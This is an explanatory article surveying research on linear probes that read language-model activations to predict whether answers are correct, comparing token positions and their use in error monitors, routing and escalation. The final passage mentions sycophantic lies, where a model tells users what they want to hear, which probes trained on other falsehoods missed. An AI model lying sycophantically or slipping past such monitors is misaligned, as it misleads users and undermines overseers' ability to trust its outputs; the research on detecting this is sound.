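# Which token positions carry a language model's confidence, and what this means for monitoring

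## How confidence is read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the wording is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. While the model reads a question and writes its reply, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier that takes these activations as input can often predict whether the reply is correct. The classifier's accuracy depends on which point in the text the activations come from.

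The choice of token position matters most to people who build monitors, systems that score a model's activity and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The studies that could guide them do not all agree, partly because "confidence" refers to different quantities in different studies.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) defines a token as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62. The vector that one layer outputs at one token is called an activation, or a hidden state in many papers. Gemma produces 1,240 activations for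 a 20-token reply, so reading confidence from them requires choosing both a layer and a token.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step from one layer to the next as

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. Each layer adds to a running total, which the field calls the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on every token separately. Attention moves information between tokens: at each position it takes a weighted average of vectors computed at other positions and adds the result.

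In models that generate text, attention is causal, meaning that the weights on all later positions are zero. The activation at a token therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) relied on this twice in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They gave a model its own earlier answer as part of a new prompt, reasoning that reading a text and generating it produce the same activations if everything before it is the same. They also reasoned that if a request for a confidence rating comes after the line break that follows the answer, the activation there cannot reflect the request.

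An activation can still help to predict text that the model has not yet written. At the end of a question, it may carry information about how well the model handles questions of that kind, which is evidence about the coming answer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cautions that information about later text may reflect anticipation, or may only be useful for the prediction the model is making now. The activation at the end of a prompt also cannot fully determine whether the answer will be right. A model that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, even though that activation is identical in both. For this reason Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, call reading at that point "inherently inaccurate".

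We can name the positions using their example. The question is "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and the response begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

| Position | Token in the example | Text that can affect the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question mark or, in a chat model, the end of the marker that opens the model's turn | The question |
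| First generated token | "The" | The question and one word of the response |
| Token before the answer | "is" | The question and the lead-in |
| Answer tokens | "Hartford" | Everything up to and including the answer |
| Post-answer token | The comma | The finished answer and the fact that it has ended |
| Last generated token | "city" | The whole response so far |

The model picks each token using the last layer's activation at the previous token. So it picks "Hartford" using the activation at "is", and the activation at "Hartford" exists only after that word is in the text.

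Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, whatever comes afterwards. Replacing "iconic" with "old" leaves the answer right, but replacing "Hartford" with "Boston" makes it wrong. They found the answer inside a long response with simple matching rules, or with a second language model when the rules were not enough. Answer tokens gave them their strongest signal. If the software splits the name into "Hart" and "ford", there is a first and a last answer token, and researchers have to specify which one they read. When a user asks the model afterwards how sure it is, another relevant position is the token just before the model states its confidence, which is a colon in Kumaran and colleagues' prompts.

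### Linear probes

The small classifier that reads an activation is a probe. The usual kind is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a single number added to w·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

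Training a probe means finding w and b from labelled examples. Orgad and colleagues used up to 10,000 training questions per dataset and let the model answer freely. They graded each answer against a reference, threw out refusals, and stored the activation at one token and one layer with a label of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Logistic regression then found the w and b whose outputs best fit the labels. They repeated this for each token position and chose the layer using questions held back from the fitting. The language model itself does not change. Each model needs its own labels, because they record whether that model's answers were correct.

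Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer a simpler method, which sets w to the average activation of the true examples minus the average activation of the false ones. Logistic regression can shift its direction to compensate for another feature that varies in the data. In their tests, the difference of averages classified about as well as logistic regression, and its directions had more influence on the model's output.

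A probe with a high score may be detecting the topic of the question, which correlates with difficulty, rather than the model's confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) checked for this by comparing the probe with a classifier given only the question's weighted word counts. In 9 of 11 settings with factual questions, the probe at the first informative layer did no better than the classifier. At its best layer, the probe beat the classifier in all 11 settings, by 0.04 to 0.13 on the AUROC scale explained below, though choosing the best of 21 depths somewhat inflates the probe's score. Another check, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains.

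Probes for truth date mostly from 2022 and 2023, when Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Li and colleagues trained classifiers on activations to separate true text from false. Kumaran and colleagues report that Azaria and Mitchell reached 60 to 80% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that those probes failed on statements containing the word "not", and Marks and Tegmark took that dispute as the starting point for their study.

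### Ranking and calibration

Most studies grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, all but 0.4 and 0.6 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

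AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. Halving would, however, change what the scores mean if they are read as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between scores and frequencies, so about 70% of the answers that score 0.7 should be correct. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each bin, giving fuller bins more weight. In the example, three of the five answers are correct, so a probe that gave all five a score of 0.6 would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, and its scores would not help find the errors.

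Something close to this happens in practice. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070. But after calibration it stayed near the overall share of correct answers, and it scored only half as high on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.032 against 0.064). A monitor that flags the most doubtful replies depends on ranking, since its builder can set the threshold anywhere, while calibration matters to a user who reads "0.9" as nine chances in ten.

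### Five quantities under one name

Token probability is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean. For example, if "Hart" had probability 0.9 and "ford" 0.4, the answer scores 0.6. The score depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, across 20 combinations of model and dataset. When the answers followed only the question, their average score was 0.149, with an AUROC of 0.568. When they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, the same answers averaged 0.732, with an AUROC of 0.757.

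A probe trained on labels of right and wrong answers estimates the probability that an answer is correct, which differs from the probability the model assigns to a token. For example, a model can put low probability on "Hartford" merely because the answer could equally well have begun with "The city of Hartford".

Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of several sampled answers scatter. One asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes

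H = −Σ q log₂ q

over the shares q of the groups. With five samples, *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes, H runs from 0 bits when all agree to 2.32 when all differ. Three answers of "Hartford" and two of "New Haven" give 0.97. The weak spot is a model that makes the same mistake every time: its semantic entropy is zero. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token probability could in principle still catch such a case, if the model gives its repeated wrong answer a low probability.

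Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It varies a good deal with how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen models for a number from 0 to 100, a verbal label, and a choice between answering and passing, and the correlations among the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. A related measure, P(True), combines elements of stated confidence and token probability. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) defines it as the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether its previous answer is correct.

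The fifth quantity is the truth of a statement that the model reads but did not write. Marks and Tegmark used sentences such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". A false statement can have more probable wording than a true one. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the most probable country, which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and the log probability of the text was +0.85 on plain statements about cities, but −0.63 and −0.89 on two sets of negated statements. A probe trained only on plain statements could therefore seem to detect truth when it was tracking probable wording.

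Studies of token position often measure different quantities from this list, so two studies can find different best positions without contradicting each other. Orgad and colleagues predict whether the model's own answer is correct, while Kumaran and colleagues mainly trace stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues probe the last prompt token to predict whether semantic entropy will be above the median, and they warn against taking this as the depth at which a model "knows it is right". Some of these quantities are weakly related. Over all their test questions, Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and the probe's score. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence.

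### Information a probe can decode and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that information is present at a position, but not that the model uses it there. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers may never use. Kumaran and colleagues could decode both correctness and stated confidence at positions where changing the activations had no effect on the confidence the model reported. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse in image models that count objects, where changing the activation at some positions flips the prediction even though a probe recovers little about the count there.

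Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap for one truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. They broke the activation into separate features, then deleted small groups of them while the model judged statements it had been told to answer falsely. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe and also affected the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of its true/false answers. Deleting the same number of features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The experiment covered a single model and a one-word task, but the ordering held on statements not used to choose the features.

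Decodable information may be enough for an alarm, but claims about how a model produces its confidence require an intervention, in which the researcher changes something inside the network and observes the output. Four kinds of intervention recur in this literature.

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength. To get v, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations from 25 trials in which the model's stated confidence was "Almost certain" and subtracted the average from 25 trials in which it was "No chance". If adding v at a token raises the model's stated confidence, the direction has influence at that token. Barez and colleagues caution that the added vector may disturb several features at once, so a change in stated confidence does not reveal the mechanism.

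Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is true, and saved every activation. They then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto" and inserted the saved activations one at a time, for each token and layer. If inserting an activation moved the output from FALSE towards TRUE, that activation carried information the model used to produce its answer. A common variant corrupts the input and restores a single activation to measure how much of the original behaviour returns.

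Ablation removes information from an activation h, either by replacing h with its average over many trials or by deleting only the part that lies along a probe's direction w, which leaves h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If the output gets worse, the model needed the removed information. An unchanged output is ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Attention blocking sets the attention weights between two chosen positions to zero over a range of layers, so that no information can pass directly from one to the other. This can show the route that information takes. Kumaran and colleagues used it to trace stated confidence from the answer to the line break after it, and then to the position where the model outputs it. A null result is again weak evidence, because information can still pass indirectly through the tokens in between.

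## The last prompt token, before the answer begins

Before a language model writes its first word, it runs the whole prompt through its layers in one pass, called the prefill. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last prompt token is the only one whose activation can draw on the entire prompt. The model also uses that activation to pick the first word of its reply. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adds that reading the activation at this point keeps the model's own output from contaminating the measurement.

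In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried several of the formatting tokens that end a chat prompt and kept whichever worked best. Studies of "the last prompt token" may therefore use slightly different positions.

Since no answer exists yet, a probe can only estimate how likely the model is to produce a right one. Lugoloobi and colleagues call this the expected success rate:

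s(q) = P(a is correct), where a is an answer sampled from the model for question q

If a model correctly answers "Hartford" in eight of ten samples, its success rate on the question is about 0.8. The rate depends on the model, the question and the sampling settings, all of which are fixed once the prompt is complete.

### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) wanted to estimate semantic entropy with less compute. The usual method samples five to ten answers to every question, whereas their probe estimates from a single activation whether those answers would differ in meaning.

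The researchers first had the model answer each training question by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and stored the activations. To make the labels, they then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A second language model grouped the ten by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. The researchers computed the entropy from the sizes of the groups. They divided the questions into high and low entropy, choosing the threshold that left the least variation within the two sets, and fitted a logistic regression to predict these labels from the stored activations. No step requires the correct answer, so any collection of questions can serve as training data.

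The tests compared probes at the last prompt token with probes at the last response token before the end marker. They covered four question sets and, for short answers, four models of up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the end of the response predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and probes at the last prompt token did only slightly worse. Probes at both positions also worked when two 70-billion-parameter models answered in full sentences.

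The small loss makes sense because semantic entropy describes the spread of answers the model might give, which is the same whichever answer it writes. The written answer can still offer extra evidence about that spread. Catching a wrong answer is a different task, and Kossen and colleagues ran their main hallucination tests at the end of the response. There, probes trained on entropy and probes trained on correctness performed similarly on familiar datasets. On unseen datasets, the entropy probes were ahead by 0.08 to 0.11 AUROC for short answers from three small models. Those results provide little evidence of how well an entropy probe at the last prompt token would detect errors.

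BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, contains many yes/no questions, which allow few distinct answers and so tend to have low entropy. Even the early layers of Llama-2-7B gave very high AUROCs on it, and the researchers think that recognising a yes/no question was probably enough to produce these scores. More reassuringly, when they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell accordingly, although its training data had included no such passages. That test also used the end of the response.

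### Predicting correctness from the question alone

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes at the end of the question to predict directly whether the model would answer correctly. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and greedy decoding. Their probe uses the difference of averages described earlier, here between questions the model went on to answer correctly and the rest. They fitted this direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier that did not use the answering model's activations, only embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model.

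| Test questions | Probe's AUROC across six models | Text classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training subject) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

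On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so success on the training subject is weak evidence that a probe has found anything about the model. Transfer to new subjects is better evidence, because the text classifier's accuracy fell sharply there while the probe kept most of its accuracy on people and cities. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the best score on medals. The probe also needed little data. It gave robust results with 160 questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

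The trivia direction worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed on GSM8K, where the model has to work through several steps. The last prompt token can still hold information about success on such problems. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics problems, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over three test sets for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under greedy decoding, against 0.64 for a classifier using word counts. The useful direction for mathematics therefore seems to differ from the one for trivia, so a system that handles both would need training examples of both.

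A probe that predicts well at this position may be tracking something other than the model's chance of answering correctly. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Their probes, reading the same kind of activation for both targets, predicted human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. Human difficulty and model difficulty overlap, and simple features of a question sometimes predict errors about as well as a probe does. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives question type as one such feature.

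Some of the models in *No Answer Needed* occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. The questions that led to them scored even lower on the correctness direction than questions the models tried to answer but got wrong. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its high-scoring errors included near misses, such as giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The researchers conclude that the direction could also be called a confidence direction.

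Kazei tested the connection with refusals by intervening in models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A probe at the last prompt token separated coming refusals from coming wrong answers. It was more accurate than the best prediction from features of the prompt, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. On the same benchmark, Qwen's activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most 3 points, which was within the noise. Pushing Qwen's activation along the refusal direction made replies open like refusals, but only about a third of them ended as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activation produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the activation the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the originally correct answers intact. In this model, then, the direction controls how the reply opens and has little to do with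 whether the model has the fact. A low probe score at this position and an "I don't know" may occur together even if the model doesn't use one to gauge the other. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that this position has only a weak causal effect on the confidence a model later states.

### Two answers, one activation

Suppose someone asks the Connecticut question twice, with sampling switched on. The first reply is "Hartford" and the second is "New Haven". Both replies follow the same activation at the last prompt token, so any probe there gives them the same score. A score high enough for "Hartford" is too high for "New Haven". More training data or a better classifier cannot fix this, because the probe's input is identical in both cases. Once the city name is in the text, the activations differ, and a probe could use that difference to score the two replies separately.

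Reading confidence before generation limits how well a probe can separate correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly 90% of the time, and the other half 30% of the time. A perfect probe before generation would give scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If we draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, the correct one has the higher score in about 66% of pairs, and the scores tie in 31%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.81, which is the highest any probe at this position can reach on these questions. A probe that reads the answer is not subject to this limit.

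The ceiling comes from random sampling. With greedy decoding, the prompt in principle determines the answer, and so whether it will be right. A simple probe may still fail to predict this, because the model keeps computing as it writes. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at three levels of reasoning effort, taking the majority of five sampled answers. From low to high effort, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the lost information was still present in a form that a linear probe could not use. However, the network did worse than the linear probe at medium effort and did not improve predictions of success rates.

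If the target before generation is a probability, a label of right or wrong from a single answer is a crude stand-in for it. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, replaced it with the error rate over N sampled answers:

ŷ = (1/N) Σ Z_j

where Z_j is 1 if sample j is wrong and 0 if it is right. They call this a soft target. With N = 10 and three wrong answers, the label is 0.3. Suppose that a model gives "Hartford" a probability of 40%, "New Haven" 35% and "Bridgeport" 25%. Greedy decoding picks "Hartford" and the usual label records a success, although 60% of sampled answers would be wrong. The soft target averages 0.6 over repeated draws of ten. It varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), here about 0.15. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that no other unbiased estimate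 computed from the same right-or-wrong results varies less.

Unlike the probes above, theirs takes a learned weighted average of the activations at all prompt tokens, so its results show what information the whole prompt makes available before generation. The last prompt token alone may hold less. They trained the attention probe on five models with up to 9 billion parameters and three sets of open questions, each with a passage to consult. Soft targets equalled or beat right-or-wrong labels in every case. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, they raised Llama-2-7B's AUROC from 0.601 to 0.655, but two other models gained nothing. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, soft targets made the probe worse, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC from 0.744 to 0.570.

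### Reading before and after the answer

Several studies take measurements both before and after the answer begins in the same models, which removes many of the differences that make results hard to compare. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled multiple-choice comparison in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They used four sizes of Qwen3.5, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They trained linear probes on the last layer using 1,000 questions, once before generation and once after one generated token.

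*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) compares probes on the last prompt token with probes on the last answer token in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about a passage in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The probes were trained only on pure Hindi or pure English.

| Study and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
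| Yeom and colleagues: multiple choice, instruction-tuned | 0.746 | 0.751 | 0.005 |
| Yeom and colleagues: multiple choice, base | 0.722 | 0.752 | 0.030 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev: Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.004 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev: SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.043 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev: HotpotQA | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.065 |
| Singh: Hinglish questions on a passage | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.032 |

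All figures are averages over models, whose results varied considerably, and those for Miftakhova and Zaytsev come from soft-target probes. Among the instruction-tuned models that Yeom and colleagues tested, two did slightly worse after generation. The 2-billion-parameter model contributed most to the average gain for base models, with a gain of 0.080, while the largest base model gained nothing. On HotpotQA the gain ranged from zero for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.139 for Qwen2.5-7B. In Singh's test the answer position did better in all six comparisons, but the models rarely answered Hinglish questions correctly (Mistral in under 1% of cases), so the exact values are based on few correct answers.

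Multiple-choice questions narrow the gap because the options are in the prompt and the reply is one letter, so the activation at the last prompt token is a single step from the probabilities of A, B, C and D. That activation already contains the choice, and after greedy decoding the letter itself adds almost nothing. The same reasoning may explain why base models gain more. Yeom and colleagues found that, on short open questions, base models often begin with a line break, while instruction-tuned models start to answer at once. A base model may therefore have computed less of its answer when the prompt ends.

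An open answer has more room to go wrong after its first token. Yeom and colleagues looked at wrong answers to short open questions where the model had put a probability of at least 0.2 on first tokens that fitted the correct answer. In about 80% of these cases, the reply began with a fitting token and went wrong later, for instance by continuing "Adam" with "Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. The first token predicted at the last prompt token looks right in such replies, even though the full answer is wrong.

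How much a probe gains from reading the answer seems to depend more on whether the question needs intermediate steps than on the answer's length. Natural Questions and HotpotQA both call for short answers, but reading the answer helped far more on HotpotQA, where the model has to connect several facts. On RAGTruth, which has long answers based on supplied documents, Miftakhova and Zaytsev found no consistent advantage to probing after generation, though no probe there scored above 0.68.

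The type of probe also matters. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, a probe on the plain average of all prompt activations had a mean AUROC of 0.75 over four models, compared with 0.92 for the same kind of probe on the answer. With the attention probe, the scores were 0.90 for the prompt and 0.93 for the answer. Much of the answer's apparent advantage was therefore due to the weakness of averaging over a long prompt. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found something similar by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input, which change the activations that the probe reads. With these vectors, a probe before generation beat an ordinary linear probe at the end of the response in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Because this compares an improved method with a plain one, it doesn't show how much reading the answer would add with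 equally good probes. Orgad and colleagues used the same kind of probe at every position and got their best results at the answer tokens.

### Uses before any text appears

Computing a score at the last prompt token takes one dot product beyond the work the model already does, and it is available before the user has seen or paid for any of the answer. The score suits decisions about a question, such as which model should answer it.

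Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that used the probes' predictions to send each problem to one of several models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. They found that the reliability of the predictions limited the savings more than the choice of routing rule did. The probes predict less well at high reasoning effort, which is a problem for routing because a router is meant to avoid the expense of long reasoning.

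*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the two positions for separate jobs. The system runs on local hardware and tries the methods of answering that use the fewest resources first. Before each attempt except the last, a probe at the last prompt token estimates the chance of success, and the system skips the attempt if the estimate is too low. After an attempt, the score from a probe at the last answer token determines whether the system accepts the answer or moves on to the next method. If the final answer also scores too low, the system passes the question to a person. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to make the activations at both positions predict correctness, so the results do not carry over directly to an unmodified model.

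With four sizes of Qwen 3.5 on a server, the system answered 81.8% of medical exam questions correctly in an average of 11.6 seconds. Two earlier methods, which generate an answer before deciding whether to try a larger model, reached 69.4% and 69.7% in 11.4 seconds. Alkiek and colleagues attribute the advantage to skipping models that would probably fail. On a single device, the system chose between answering directly and reasoning first, and the time saved came from checking the direct answer once it was finished. Over three tasks, the system was on average 0.8 percentage points less accurate than reasoning on every question, and 2.7 times faster.

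A low score can also trigger retrieval, in which the system fetches sources and adds them to the prompt before the model replies. Miftakhova and Zaytsev proposed this but did not test it. The extended prompt has its own last token, so a second reading there could show whether the sources helped, provided the probe's training data included prompts with sources.

Declining to answer is the least selective option, because a score for the question applies to every answer the model might give. In the imaginary set above, refusing all the questions with a success rate of 0.3 would prevent seven wrong answers for every three right ones lost. One in ten answers to the remaining questions would still be wrong, and those errors could not be identified from the score at the last prompt token.

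## The tokens that state the answer

Once a model has written an answer, a probe can score the answer instead of only the question. Many earlier studies read the last generated token, or kept replies so short that the choice of token hardly mattered. Orgad and colleagues let models answer freely and measured which tokens in the reply best revealed errors.

### Locating the answer in a free response

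They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, with greedy decoding. The ten datasets included factual questions with and without supporting documents, arithmetic word problems, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and sentences in which the model had to work out who or what a pronoun referred to.

When a task allowed only a few answers, the researchers used simple rules to locate the answer in the response. For open questions, they first searched the response for the reference answer. If this failed, as it usually does when the response is wrong, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer. They accepted a copy only if it appeared word for word in the response, and dropped the question after five failed attempts. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, each of the four models extracted the answer from its own responses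 95 to 99% of the time.

A monitor has no reference answer to search for, so in practice a second model would have to extract every open answer. The mixed procedure may also have weakened the experiment, because correct and wrong answers were mostly located by different methods. If those methods tended to pick slightly different tokens, the probe could have used that difference. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract every answer and found by manual check that 96.6% of the extractions were correct. Their probes at the last answer token still worked well, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.89 for Llama 3 8B on four sets of questions.

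### Accuracy along the response

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe does well immediately after the prompt and then gets worse over the opening words of the reply. Its accuracy peaks at the answer, falls, and rises again near the end, though to a lower level. Orgad and colleagues saw this pattern in nearly all combinations of model and dataset they tested. They suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. The model may still have this information during the dip over the opening words, since later tokens can attend to the prompt. But a probe reads only one activation, and the activation at an opening word such as "capital" or "of" probably mostly helps predict the next routine word.

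The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models. The last row is for a detector that has no probe and instead uses the lowest probability the model gave to any answer token.

| What the detector reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Token before the last generated one | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
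| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest answer-token probability | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The last answer token did better than the first answer token and the token just before the answer, and about as well as the post-answer token. Token probabilities were also more useful when the researchers used only the answer tokens. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability in the whole response had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.74 for the lowest among the answer tokens. A harmless word such as "iconic" can also have a low probability, which isn't evidence that the answer "Hartford" is wrong.

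The gain from reading the answer tokens varies widely. On film reviews, Mistral-7B-Instruct's last prompt token gave an AUROC of 0.96, and reading the answer raised it to 0.97. For the base version of Mistral, the answer was barely better than the last generated token on TriviaQA (0.84 against 0.83), and it was worse than the last prompt token on natural language inference (0.84 against 0.88). Gains were largest where the model had to work something out, as in the arithmetic problems, which agrees with the comparison of HotpotQA and Natural Questions above.

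Because the probe scores a particular answer, it can also compare several answers to the same question, whereas a probe at the last prompt token would give them all the same score. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On TriviaQA, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy was 63% with greedy decoding, 67% when taking the most common answer and 71% when using the probe. On arithmetic, the figures were 55%, 57% and 70%. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer.

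The probe is a worse guide when the model is usually right. On trivia questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct mostly answered correctly, the probe's choice was right 89% of the time, while the most common answer was right 99% of the time. For the base version of Mistral, choosing by probe did not improve overall accuracy on TriviaQA. Some kinds of error were also harder to recognise than others. From a single answer, a probe could predict fairly well whether a model would give more than ten different answers to the same question (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but it was much worse at predicting whether the model would keep repeating one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

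### Transfer to other tasks

A probe that had learned a general sign of error should work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the scoring was generous because it counted a reversed ranking as a success, turning 0.3 into 0.7.

Orgad and colleagues then compared these scores with a detector that needs no training, the lowest logit among the answer tokens. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Probes trained on another dataset rarely beat this detector, so most of the apparent transfer could have come from information already visible in the model's output. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills. They carried over among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require recalling facts, and among three tests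 of common-sense reasoning. The researchers conclude that models represent truthfulness in several skill-specific ways.

A direction that works for two datasets can exist even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. Training on a single dataset does not favor the shared direction over one that works only on that dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* reports an extreme case. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, scored 0.18 to 0.47 on a second dataset, HaluEval, worse than guessing. A new probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the first. Training on three datasets together raised the AUROC on an unseen fourth by 0.23 to 0.42 in three models.

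*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on other kinds of falsehood missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds at once did well on each. This shows that a common direction exists for those datasets, but it doesn't show how well a probe would do on a kind of falsehood absent from its training data.

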